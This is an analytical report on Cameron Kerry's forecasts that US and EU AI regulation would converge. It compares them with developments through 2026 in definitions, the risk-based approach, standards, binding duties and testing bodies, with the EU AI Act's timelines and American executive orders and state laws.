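# Cameron Kerry's expectation that US and EU AI rules would converge, and what happened

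## Who is Cameron Kerry, and what would it mean for US and EU AI rules to converge?

Cameron F. Kerry is an American lawyer and former government official who works on technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. From 2020 on he argued, mostly with co-authors, that the United States and the European Union could and should bring their rules for artificial intelligence closer together. The EU adopted a binding AI law in 2024, while the US federal government has no comparable law and has relied mainly on presidential orders and voluntary guidance. Whether the two sets of rules have converged depends a good deal on which rules are compared and what counts as convergence.

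Kerry served at the US Department of Commerce from 2009 to 2013, as general counsel and later as acting secretary. He led the Obama administration's work on consumer privacy there, which made him one of the EU's main American counterparts on commercial data privacy, according to Brookings' *Cameron F. Kerry, Former Acting Secretary and General Counsel of Commerce* (2013). He joined Brookings in December 2013. He came to AI from a field where American and European rules already differed and companies had to work under both.

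### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

Most of Kerry's statements on AI rules come from the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, founded in 2019. It began as a dialogue among Canada, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, and later added Australia, Japan and Singapore. These seven governments represent almost half of world GDP (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*). The forum addresses much of its advice to all seven, so readers interested only in the US and EU have to pick out what applies to those two. Kerry now leads the forum with Elham Tabassi of Brookings and Andrea Renda of CEPS.

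The forum mainly holds roundtables, which it calls AI dialogues. Senior officials and experts from companies, universities and civil society usually discuss one or two topics at each. In late 2022 the topics included the EU's procedures for checking AI systems and the treatment of general-purpose AI. In October 2023 the participants ranked the areas where they thought governments most needed to cooperate. The latest dialogue in Brookings's record is the 29th, held on 31 March 2026. The three most recent dealt with national AI strategies, the energy use of data centres and the uneven spread of AI's economic gains. Kerry and his co-authors draw on the discussions, interviews and their own research for their reports. The forum cannot make or enforce rules.

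Companies with a stake in whether the rules converge help fund both institutes. Brookings gets more than 80% of its revenue from gifts and grants. In the year to June 2025, Amazon gave it between $500,000 and $999,999, Meta between $250,000 and $499,999, and Microsoft between $100,000 and $249,999, according to Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026). The Andrew H. and Ann R. Tisch Foundation, which shares its name with Kerry's fellowship, gave an amount in the same range as Microsoft. Several foreign governments also gave money, including Sweden and Norway. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025, according to the list Brookings (2026) publishes to comply with congressional rules.

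CEPS depends more on public money. It receives just over 40% of its income from EU institutions and about 14% from membership fees, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Google, Meta and Microsoft are members, and no member can contribute more than 2.5% of CEPS's annual income.

Large technology companies sell AI on both sides of the Atlantic and would gain from matching rules. The EU also has an interest in other governments adopting its approach. Kerry and his co-authors state that no donation influenced their 2021 findings, and the donor lists give no reason to doubt them. But their argument for common rules rests partly on lower costs for business, so it is fair for readers to know which businesses support the institutes making it.

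### Five layers of convergence

Convergence means that US and EU rules become more alike over time. They can do so in one respect while drifting apart in another, which is why a single yes or no is not much use. The question splits into five layers:

- principles and definitions, meaning the qualities governments want from AI (fairness, say, or security) and what they count as AI in the first place
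- the risk-based approach, under which duties grow with the danger of a use
- technical standards, the written methods by which engineers test, document and manage a system
- binding duties, which a company must fulfil or face a penalty
- bodies for testing and cooperation, such as government institutes that examine AI models and councils in which officials meet

Interoperability is a more modest aim than convergence. Two sets of rules are interoperable if they differ but a company can use the same work to comply with both. One way to achieve this is mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the other's test results and neither has to rewrite its law.

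Cooperation requires even less, since officials can exchange information for years without changing a single rule, and their rules can move apart while they do it. Kerry and colleagues borrow a scale of regulatory cooperation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scale runs from dialogue, the lightest form, where they place their own forum, through mutual recognition, joint standard setting and regulatory provisions in trade agreements, to complete harmonisation through supranational institutions. They also warn against taking international cooperation to mean "complete global harmonization", because countries legitimately differ in their legal traditions, economies and priorities. It would therefore be unfair to judge Kerry's expectation by whether US and EU rules became identical.

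### The EU AI Act

To see how much each layer matters, suppose an American company sells the same software to employers in Chicago and Munich. The software reads job applications, scores each candidate against the job description and shows the recruiter the top five.

In Munich this product falls under the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and it became law in 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, calls it essentially product safety legislation, because it treats AI systems as products that must be safe before their makers sell them. How much a maker must do depends on the risk the system poses.

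The Act bans some practices outright, including harmful manipulation, certain kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are allowed but face the most requirements. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as cars, toys and medical devices. Others are standalone systems that threaten people's rights more than their physical safety, and the Act lists them by use, such as hiring, detecting cheating in exams and predicting crime. For chatbots and AI-generated images, the Act requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI. Most remaining systems face no new requirements.

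The CV screener is high-risk. In its examples for employers, the European Commission puts tools that score or rank candidates in this class even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are still a main input to the decision. A tool that only organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database is not high-risk. The company is American, but the Act still applies because it covers anyone who puts a system on the EU market. It also covers users abroad if the system's output is used in the EU.

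The company must therefore run a risk-management process, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. It must also register the system in an EU database and show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets these requirements. The company can assess a hiring tool itself, but some other high-risk systems must be assessed by an outside body. European standards organisations are writing technical standards for these requirements, and a company that follows them is presumed to have complied, so in practice the standards determine much of what the law requires. The highest fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

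Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against intruders. The Commission supervises all these developers directly through its AI Office. EU lawmakers added these rules after the 2021 proposal as generative AI spread, especially after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so people who compared American plans with the EU proposal in 2021 could not take them into account.

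The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to arrive in stages. Article 113, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*, originally set these dates:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, the supervisory bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including duties for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring tools |
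| 2 August 2027 | Duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

EU lawmakers have since moved the date when the rules start to apply to hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the amended text of *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Three American instruments

The US federal government can act on AI through statutes, executive orders or voluntary frameworks, which differ greatly in how long they are likely to last.

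A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Repealing a statute takes the same steps, so statutes are hard to both pass and remove. At the Commerce Department, Kerry helped get a major overhaul of patent law through Congress, and it is still in force. He also drafted privacy legislation based on the White House's blueprint, but Congress never passed it. On AI, Congress has written a definition into a defence statute, but it has not imposed anything like the AI Act's duties on the makers of hiring software.

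An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct them to write guidance, buy only certain products or use powers that a statute already gives them, but it cannot create new powers over companies. The next president can revoke it with a signature. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Actions that agencies have already taken under an order may remain in effect for a while after it is revoked, though the new president can tell agencies to undo those too.

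The main voluntary framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, issued in January 2023. It sets out how an organisation can find, measure and reduce the risks of its AI systems. NIST can rewrite or withdraw it without asking Congress, but a company that has built its internal procedures around the framework can keep them. A customer's contract or a state law can also give the framework more force by referring to it.

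An EU regulation is most like a US statute. The EU needed the consent of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, even to postpone the AI Act's dates. An American executive order could closely match the AI Act one year and be revoked the next, while the EU's rules stayed the same.

### What the company would save

If US and EU rules share only principles and definitions, the firm with customers in Chicago and Munich saves a few hours of lawyers' time. It can settle once whether its product counts as AI and write one public statement about fairness and accountability. It still has to prepare all the documentation the EU requires, and the shared principles don't specify which test its engineers should run.

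Governments can agree that duties should follow risk and still rank the same product differently, so a shared risk-based approach does less to align their rules than one might expect. The AI Act names hiring as a high-risk use. Guidance from the White House budget office, which Kerry and colleagues quote, told US agencies to consider whether the expected costs of a harm exceed the expected benefits. If a CV screener saves employers a lot of time, its benefits might well outweigh those costs.

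Matching technical standards would save the firm money, because it could run one test for bias, keep one risk-management process and write one set of documentation. In Munich, that work would support the presumption that the firm complies with the AI Act. In Chicago, the firm could show the same documentation to customers who expect it to follow the NIST framework. This interoperability would be enough for most of the engineering, but the laws would still differ, and only the European one would require registration and carry fines.

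If the US and EU imposed matching binding duties, the firm could build one product and have its lawyers review it once. Kerry and colleagues argue that diverging rules may force developers to build variations of their models and to collect and store data in different ways, and that these costs are hardest on smaller firms. Their argument is strong where both governments impose strict duties that conflict, but weaker where one government imposes almost none. The firm in the example already pays for compliance in Munich and would gain little from an American copy of the AI Act, while a competitor that sells only in the United States would face a new expense. The firm might also sell its European version everywhere because one version is cheaper to maintain. EU rules would then spread without any agreement between governments, a process known as the Brussels effect.

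Shared testing bodies would matter less to the firm than to its suppliers. If the CV screener runs on a large language model and European officials accepted an American testing institute's results, the model's developer would need to test it only once.

### Forecasts, recommendations and verdicts

An expectation about convergence can receive one of four verdicts. It is met if the expected change happened, and partly met if the change happened only in some respects or only for a time. It is not met if the change didn't happen or the rules moved the other way. It is impossible to judge if the writer named neither a date nor a measure. Each verdict also needs a date, because a president can quickly revoke an executive order, and a verdict that was right in 2023 may be wrong in 2025.

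These verdicts apply to forecasts, but much of what Kerry wrote consists of conditional forecasts and recommendations. In the CV screener example, "The US and the EU will use the same bias test by 2025" is a forecast, and events can prove it wrong. "If Congress passes a law on hiring software, the two sides will agree on a test" is a conditional forecast, which can be scored only if Congress passes the law. "The US and the EU should use the same bias test" is a recommendation, which may be good advice even if both governments ignore it.

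The statements that are hardest to judge say that something "could" happen. Calling an agreement achievable in the short term means that it is feasible as well as desirable. If no agreement follows, that doesn't prove the claim wrong, because one may still have been possible. It would be unfair to Kerry to count every such statement as a failed prediction, but if they were all excused as advice, he could never be wrong. This report therefore treats "could" as a judgement of feasibility and gives it less weight than "will".

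## What did Kerry and his co-authors expect?

Between 2020 and 2024, Kerry and his co-authors expected American and European AI rules to partly converge, but they did not expect the US and the EU to adopt the same law. They were most hopeful about agreement on definitions and on the general principle that obligations should depend on risk. They mostly gave advice, often judging how feasible a step was, and rarely said outright that something would happen.

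### Two papers in 2020

Kerry and his co-authors made their earliest statements in response to a European Commission white paper, a document that presents policy ideas before any legal proposal. Published in February 2020, it suggested regulating "high-risk" AI. A month earlier, the White House had proposed ten principles for regulating AI in the private sector. Kerry, Meltzer and Engler (2020) compared the two in *The U.S. and EU should base AI regulations on shared democratic values*. Joshua Meltzer worked on digital trade at Brookings, and Alex Engler, a data scientist, studied AI's effects on society and government.

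They thought the American principles, which included fairness, privacy and public trust, resembled seven requirements that an expert group had drawn up for the Commission. The two sides, they wrote in the Brookings commentary, "both agree on the need for AI regulation". This described 2020 and was not a forecast, and it was generous to the White House, because the American principles also told agencies to avoid rules that needlessly hold back AI. The three authors also expected the white paper to "raise eyebrows" in the United States. They recommended a transatlantic dialogue to align the rules, which might then become de facto standards for everyone else.

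In June 2020, Meltzer, Kerry and Engler sent the Commission a formal response to its white paper. In that response, *The importance and opportunities of transatlantic cooperation on AI*, they wrote that US-EU cooperation "will be a model for global convergence around AI regulations and standards". This is the closest any of the papers comes to an outright prediction.

Even here, the three predict only that the rest of the world would converge on a model set by the US and the EU. They assume that the two would cooperate, and they leave open how alike US and EU rules would become. The sentences that follow are hedged with "can". Elsewhere they warn that a failure to deepen cooperation "threatens a further splintering of the digital space", so they thought failure was possible. The fairest reading is that they expected others to follow if the US and the EU worked together. They were also trying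 to persuade the Commission, and people arguing for a policy don't usually say much about the chance that it won't be adopted.

On regulation, Kerry and his co-authors proposed that the US and EU agree on what AI rules are for, develop common ways to assess risk, and then work out the best responses together. Those responses could include new or existing law, voluntary standards and labels. An early step would be to agree on which uses count as high-risk. They also suggested that where each side wrote its own technical standards, each could recognise the other's conformity assessments.

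They also wanted regulators to compare an AI system with whatever it replaces. For example, regulators would compare the bias of a CV screener with that of the recruiters who would otherwise read the applications. A screener that was less biased than the recruiters might need little or no new regulation, whereas the AI Act classifies it as high-risk regardless of how it compares with them.

### The fuller account of 2021

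By February 2021 Joe Biden was president and the Commission was about to propose its law. Meltzer and Kerry advised the new administration in Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*. They wrote that the US and the EU had to move fast "to avoid a repeat of the divergence" over privacy. But they wanted the US to lead with its own approach rather than copy the EU's, and they worried that other governments would adopt prescriptive rules that stifled innovation and discriminated against American technology firms. They offered NIST's cybersecurity framework as a model for building on international standards.

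Kerry and his co-authors gave their most detailed statement in October 2021, six months after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, in the first full report of the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI). Kerry, Meltzer and Engler wrote it with Andrea Renda and Rosanna Fanni of CEPS. They drew on eight roundtables and made 15 recommendations: ten on regulation and data, four on technical standards and one on joint research. For many of these they also judged how soon governments could act, which helps show what they expected to happen.

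Kerry and his co-authors wrote that countries weigh rights differently, and that some prefer to regulate in advance while others let courts deal with harm afterwards. They thought these differences would "make it difficult to achieve complete regulatory convergence", but that significant convergence was still "conceivable in various areas and to various extents". Almost any outcome would fit that wording, so their individual recommendations are more informative about what they expected.

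Kerry and his co-authors were most confident about agreement on a common definition of AI, which they wrote "appears feasible and already partly underway". An OECD expert group had drafted a definition built around machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, and the Commission's proposal was close to it. The American definition, from a defence statute, differed more. It listed several alternatives, including systems "designed to think or act like a human". The five authors wanted quick action because a common definition would be much harder to reach once each government had finished its own rules.

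Kerry and his co-authors thought governments could reach general agreement on a risk-based approach in the short term, but that a shared way of classifying risks would take longer. Governments had yet to agree which harms to count, how to weigh them against benefits, which uses to forbid, who should assess a system, and what should happen once it is on sale. These are most of the questions a risk-based law has to settle. The EU proposal sorted systems into four levels of risk, while the American guidance weighed costs against benefits, so the two shared little more than the "risk-based" label and the general idea.

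At the launch event, Lynne Parker, who then ran the White House office for AI, described a growing international consensus for rules made sector by sector and use by use, "rather than a one-size-fits-all approach" (transcript, Brookings, *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values*, 2021). The Commission had just proposed a single law across sectors. Kerry and his co-authors thought people exaggerated this contrast, because the EU would have to fit its law to each sector and the White House guidance gave American agencies some common direction. They had a point about structure, but the guidance was addressed to agencies, while the AI Act would put duties directly on companies.

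Several recommendations were more modest. Governments could begin with a short list of forbidden uses, such as generalised social scoring by the state, and add to it over time. Regulators in health care, transport and finance could work together without waiting for a general AI law. Kerry and his co-authors also proposed a shared platform for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. They considered this feasible in the short term even if the rules never converged. If governments later matched the design of their sandboxes, a developer might need to go through only one.

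The five authors wrote that if governments adopted similar frameworks, cooperation might extend to the binding requirements attached to each level of risk. The adoption of similar frameworks was the step most in doubt, and the authors did not predict that Congress would pass an American AI Act.

Kerry's remarks at the launch were also modest. He said that some national experimentation and divergence is helpful, but that too much raises costs and shuts out smaller countries and specialised firms. Renda added that cooperation doesn't mean harmonising rules around the world and that "not everything is possible on day one".

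Neither Kerry's presentation nor the list of recommendations gives a year or a probability for convergence. The recommendations distinguish only between the short term and the longer term. Those terms are vague, but someone who called a step feasible in the short term in October 2021 is very unlikely to have meant 2026. Kerry was no more specific in *Remarks by Cameron Kerry, former US Acting Secretary of Commerce*, a speech to the Boston Global Forum, where he argued that no country or group of countries can operate alone.

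### Kerry on his own, 2023 and 2024

In early 2023 Kerry described how rules might also spread if companies and governments chose to use an American framework. In *NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023), which he wrote alone for Brookings, he suggested that NIST's new framework "could achieve similar uptake and influence" to the agency's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework.

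This forecast has no date either, but the comparison gives a way to test it. Kerry would have been right if, after a similar number of years, the AI framework had a record comparable to the cybersecurity framework's. By his account, a large majority of American companies applied the cybersecurity framework, and the federal government and 20 states required their agencies to use it. It was available in 15 languages. The Bank of England and Siemens used it, Italy included it in its national strategy, and Uruguay based its own framework on it.

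He also gave the example of NIST's Privacy Framework, which had much less effect. NIST released it in 2020, after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law had taken effect. Companies had already built their compliance programmes around those laws and had little use for another set of methods. Kerry expected the AI framework to do better because it came while the EU and Canada were still legislating.

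That advantage would last only until the AI Act applied. Companies selling in Europe would then build their procedures around the Act, and the AI framework could end up like the Privacy Framework, though Kerry did not take the comparison that far. NIST had published "crosswalks", documents that match parts of its framework to international standards and to the draft AI Act. These offered some protection, because a company with a good crosswalk could reuse its NIST paperwork in Europe.

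Kerry thought the framework's voluntary status might be "a feature, not a drawback", because it was easy to revise and could cover all kinds of AI without imposing the same duties on everyone. The Commission had estimated that its own proposal would apply to only 5 to 15% of AI systems. He also believed voluntary practice could help build support for legislation. In his view, the cybersecurity framework had helped build the consensus behind the security requirements in a proposed federal privacy law. The same could happen with AI, but the privacy law had only been proposed, so the example doesn't show that voluntary practice leads to binding duties.

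In March 2024 he returned to standards. In *Small yards, big tents*, Kerry (2024) recommended that governments help a wider range of people take part in writing international standards for AI and other critical technologies. He thought the standards organisations themselves would have to do the most. His advice did not include a forecast that the US and the EU would adopt the same standards.

| Date | Who | Statement | Layer | Kind |
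|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Kerry and colleagues | Both sides "agree on the need for AI regulation" | Principles and definitions | Description, followed by a recommendation |
| June 2020 | Meltzer and colleagues | Cooperation "will be a model for global convergence" | Binding duties; technical standards | Prediction that assumes cooperation |
| February 2021 | Meltzer and Kerry for Brookings | Act fast "to avoid a repeat of the divergence" | Binding duties | Recommendation |
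| October 2021 | Kerry and colleagues | A common definition "appears feasible" | Principles and definitions | Judgement of feasibility |
| October 2021 | Kerry and colleagues | General agreement "could be achieved in the short term" | Risk-based approach | Judgement of feasibility |
| October 2021 | Kerry and colleagues | A sandbox platform is "feasible in the short term" | Bodies for testing and cooperation | Judgement of feasibility |
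| October 2021 | Kerry and colleagues | "Difficult to achieve complete regulatory convergence" | Binding duties | Prediction of a limit |
| February 2023 | Kerry for Brookings | NIST's framework "could achieve similar uptake and influence" | Technical standards | Judgement of feasibility |
| March 2024 | Kerry | Governments should "enable greater participation" | Technical standards | Recommendation |

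### Two articles that Kerry did not write

Two other Brookings titles look like Kerry's forecast and its retraction. Both are by Engler, who had written with Kerry in 2020 and 2021.

The first is Brookings' *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation*, from February 2022. Engler reported that Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, saw a "lot of alignment" between the two governments. Biden's order on competition and his choice of Lina Khan to lead the Federal Trade Commission had convinced her, though neither was mainly about AI. Engler saw both governments taking on a larger role in protecting people from AI harms, but he was less optimistic than the headline, adding that this shared ambition "does not make consistent regulations especially likely".

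In 2023 Engler published *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* with Brookings. He described an American approach scattered across federal agencies, many of which were adapting to AI without new legal powers. The US had put its effort into non-regulatory work, such as the NIST framework, tests of facial recognition software and research funding. Engler still wanted the two sides to come closer. He asked the EU to apply the AI Act more flexibly in different sectors, and the US to create a legal framework for online platforms. He also wanted regulators to share what they learned about standards and sandboxes.

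The two titles contradict each other more than the articles do. Engler's 2022 article mostly described both governments becoming readier to act, while his 2023 article compared the means they had chosen. Two governments can both do more about AI while doing it in increasingly different ways. By 2022 Engler already expressed more doubt about consistent rules than he had in the submission he signed in June 2020, but that is not evidence that Kerry had changed his mind.

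### Were the reasons good enough for a forecast?

Kerry and his co-authors gave much the same reasons for convergence in each of their joint papers. Most were reasons why convergence would be useful, but a forecast also needs reasons to think governments would go through with it.

In 2021 Kerry and his colleagues cited an OECD estimate that differing rules cost the world's financial industry about $780 billion a year. They also pointed to signs that the GDPR had hurt small advertising companies more than Google and Facebook. These are good arguments for aligning rules, but they give little reason to expect it, because they also show that governments will put up with very expensive differences.

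Kerry knew this from privacy. The US and the EU set up one arrangement for transferring personal data in 2000 and another in 2016, and the EU's highest court struck down the second in 2020. The US still had no comprehensive privacy law for business. Over two decades, the two sides had worked around the difference in their laws without removing it. Meltzer and Kerry treated this history as a warning to act quickly, but they could equally have used it as a base rate, a starting estimate of how likely AI rules were to converge.

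Their best answer was that AI policy was still young. Privacy law was already well developed, whereas they thought AI rules were less tied to older legal traditions and therefore easier to align. This explains why AI might turn out differently from privacy, but the proposed AI Act already contained a good deal of older law. By their own account, it extended EU product-safety legislation and dealt with risks to the fundamental rights that EU law protects. Being early also only gave governments an opportunity to align their rules, and that opportunity was shrinking as the EU's bill moved ahead.

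Shared values are weaker support for expecting the rules to converge. By 2021, 42 countries, including the US, had signed up to the OECD's AI principles, but the principles are broad enough to fit either binding law or voluntary guidance. Kerry and his colleagues illustrated the agreement with a chart that compares the EU, Australia, Japan, Singapore and the OECD but has no column for the United States. Meltzer and Kerry admitted in Brookings's February 2021 paper that countries with common ethics can still diverge when they write those ethics into domestic law. The US and the EU had also shared democratic values throughout their dispute over privacy.

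Another argument for convergence was that the US and EU regulate risk in similar ways, contrary to the stereotype that Europe is more cautious. Meltzer and colleagues cited a 2017 report from the International Risk Governance Center for the view that American and European risk regulation had been more alike than different. The 2021 report likewise found little evidence that Europe is always more cautious. But two governments can be equally strict on average across many hazards and still disagree about a new one such as AI. Even in medical devices, a mature field where both sort products by risk, the US uses three classes and the EU four.

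China gave both governments a motive to work together. The authors feared that Beijing would export its surveillance technology and its standards, and they thought the US and the EU needed their combined economic weight to offer an alternative. But rivalry with China could just as easily persuade Washington not to burden its own companies with regulation. Europe also wanted more independence from American technology, and the 2020 submission warned that talk of "technological sovereignty" could cut off exchanges of data with the US. The danger on standards may have been less pressing than the authors' general argument suggests, since they reported in 2021 that, on anecdotal evidence, the main international bodies had so far resisted Chinese attempts to push through China-centred standards.

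American elections hardly figure in the argument. This was understandable in early 2021. Meltzer and Kerry observed that Trump's AI policies, unlike many of his others, had built on Obama's, and Biden was inheriting the result. Three presidents in a row had moved in roughly the same direction, but mostly through guidance and orders, which a later president could reverse without Congress.

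## Where did the rules converge, and where did they part?

By December 2026, the US and the EU defined AI almost the same way, and both paid more attention to the most powerful models than they had in 2024. On most other points, they had moved apart since Joe Biden left office. The EU can now fine the developers of large models, while the US federal government relies on voluntary agreements and occasional orders to individual companies. California has a law closer to the European one, but it covers only developers of the largest models.

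### The agreements of 2022 to 2024

Under Biden, the US and the EU endorsed many texts on AI, most of them non-binding. Their main forum was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), where senior officials discussed technology policy. Its plan for AI, the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), created three expert groups to work on shared terms, on standards and tools, and on tracking risks. The roadmap only suggested activities, and it acknowledged that the two sides might disagree about who should assess risks and how much to leave to voluntary measures, which was the main obstacle to matching laws.

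| Text | Date | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| TTC joint roadmap | 1 December 2022 | Nobody |
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Federal agencies, and developers of the largest models |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI | 30 October 2023 | Nobody; companies could choose to follow it |
| OECD's revised definition of AI | November 2023 | Nobody, until EU lawmakers put it into the AI Act |
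| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | First met in November 2024 | Nobody |

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was the exception. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the results of safety tests. At the end of 2024, the US required more of AI developers than the EU did, because none of the AI Act's duties applied yet. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the EU's first bans took effect 13 days later.

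### Principles and definitions

US and EU rules came closest in how they define AI. The OECD's revised definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. EU lawmakers copied it into the AI Act almost word for word. Biden's executive order used a federal definition that became law in January 2021 and follows the OECD's older wording. The newer wording also covers systems whose objectives nobody stated explicitly, but the difference would rarely matter to a company.

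This agreement survived the change of president. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 told agencies to look for Biden-era AI measures to undo, but it kept the same statutory definition. California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) uses the OECD's newer wording. The statutory definition also stays the same under Trump's September 2026 order, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, as reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

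The US and the EU moved apart on AI principles. At the end of 2024, both still endorsed the OECD's principles and the Hiroshima code, and the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that called for protection against discrimination by algorithms. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and criticised EU technology laws. The EU and about 60 countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and the UK declined.

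The US and EU both say they want unbiased AI, but they now define bias differently. In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan and Trump signed three orders, on "woke AI", data centre permits and exports of American AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The first order directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both qualities. The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a hiring tool to look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination.

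### The risk-based approach

In late 2024 American and European ideas about risk looked fairly similar, at least for the government's use of AI. In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test and monitor any system that affected people's rights or safety, including hiring tools. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law on discrimination by high-risk systems, the closest American equivalent to the AI Act's treatment of the CV screener. The law would have covered private employers too.

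In April 2025 the Trump administration's budget office replaced the memo but kept some of its requirements. It merged the memo's two categories into one, called "high-impact" AI, and still required agencies to test such systems and assess their effects. The memo didn't cover private employers, though. Colorado's law would have, but the administration opposed it. The Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

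Meanwhile the EU postponed its own rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The Parliament approved it in mid-June 2026, keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach, according to a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval by 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. A timeline from the Parliament's research service, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, gives the dates as finally adopted:

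| What applies | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans, including one on apps that make fake nude images | None | 2 December 2026 |

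In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU mainly gave itself more time rather than moving towards the American position. She regrets this, because she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. The dates support her reading, since the CV screener is still high-risk and its maker still has to meet the Act's requirements, only 16 months later. During those months, employers in Munich and Chicago are in more similar positions than lawmakers intended, although the two governments have not agreed on anything.

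The US and EU rules did come closer in singling out the most powerful models. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶. Under a federal order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models need attention, after classified tests of how well they can hack. All three governments worry about much the same models, but their tests differ, so a model can fall under one set of rules and not another.

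### Technical standards

By the end of 2024 the two sides had made modest progress on standards. The TTC's experts published a list of 65 shared terms in 2023 and expanded it the next year. NIST published its crosswalks to the draft AI Act, and an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. The roadmap's plan for a public collection of shared tests and metrics had mostly not been carried out.

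Since then the EU has been slow to produce standards for the US to align with. The Commission asked European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The rest are still in preparation. The European bodies could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights.

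By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice from July 2025. Following the code is a practical way to comply, but only following an official European standard gives a developer a legal presumption of compliance.

The US AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. Much of the framework would be unaffected, since its basic steps don't depend on those references. But one of its aims is managing harmful bias, an area where the AI Act places substantial requirements on hiring tools. If NIST weakens that part, the firm in Chicago will have less American paperwork to reuse in Munich.

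The plan also said that international bodies had produced vague codes of conduct and burdensome rules, and it called for American officials to argue for standards that reflect American values. The Biden administration had endorsed one such code in the G7. By December 2026 the US and EU were no closer on standards than two years earlier, though many of the European standards can still change because of the delay in Brussels.

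### Binding duties

The US and EU differ most in what the law requires. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models that took effect a year earlier. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. US federal law gives no agency comparable powers over AI models in general.

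Some American states have passed laws instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. Both laws deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as helping someone make biological weapons. The table compares them with the EU's duties for models with systemic risk and the federal order of June 2026.

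| Rule | Models covered | Main duties | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
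| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal order of 2 June 2026 | Models the NSA designates | None; developers may give the government early access | None | Voluntary |

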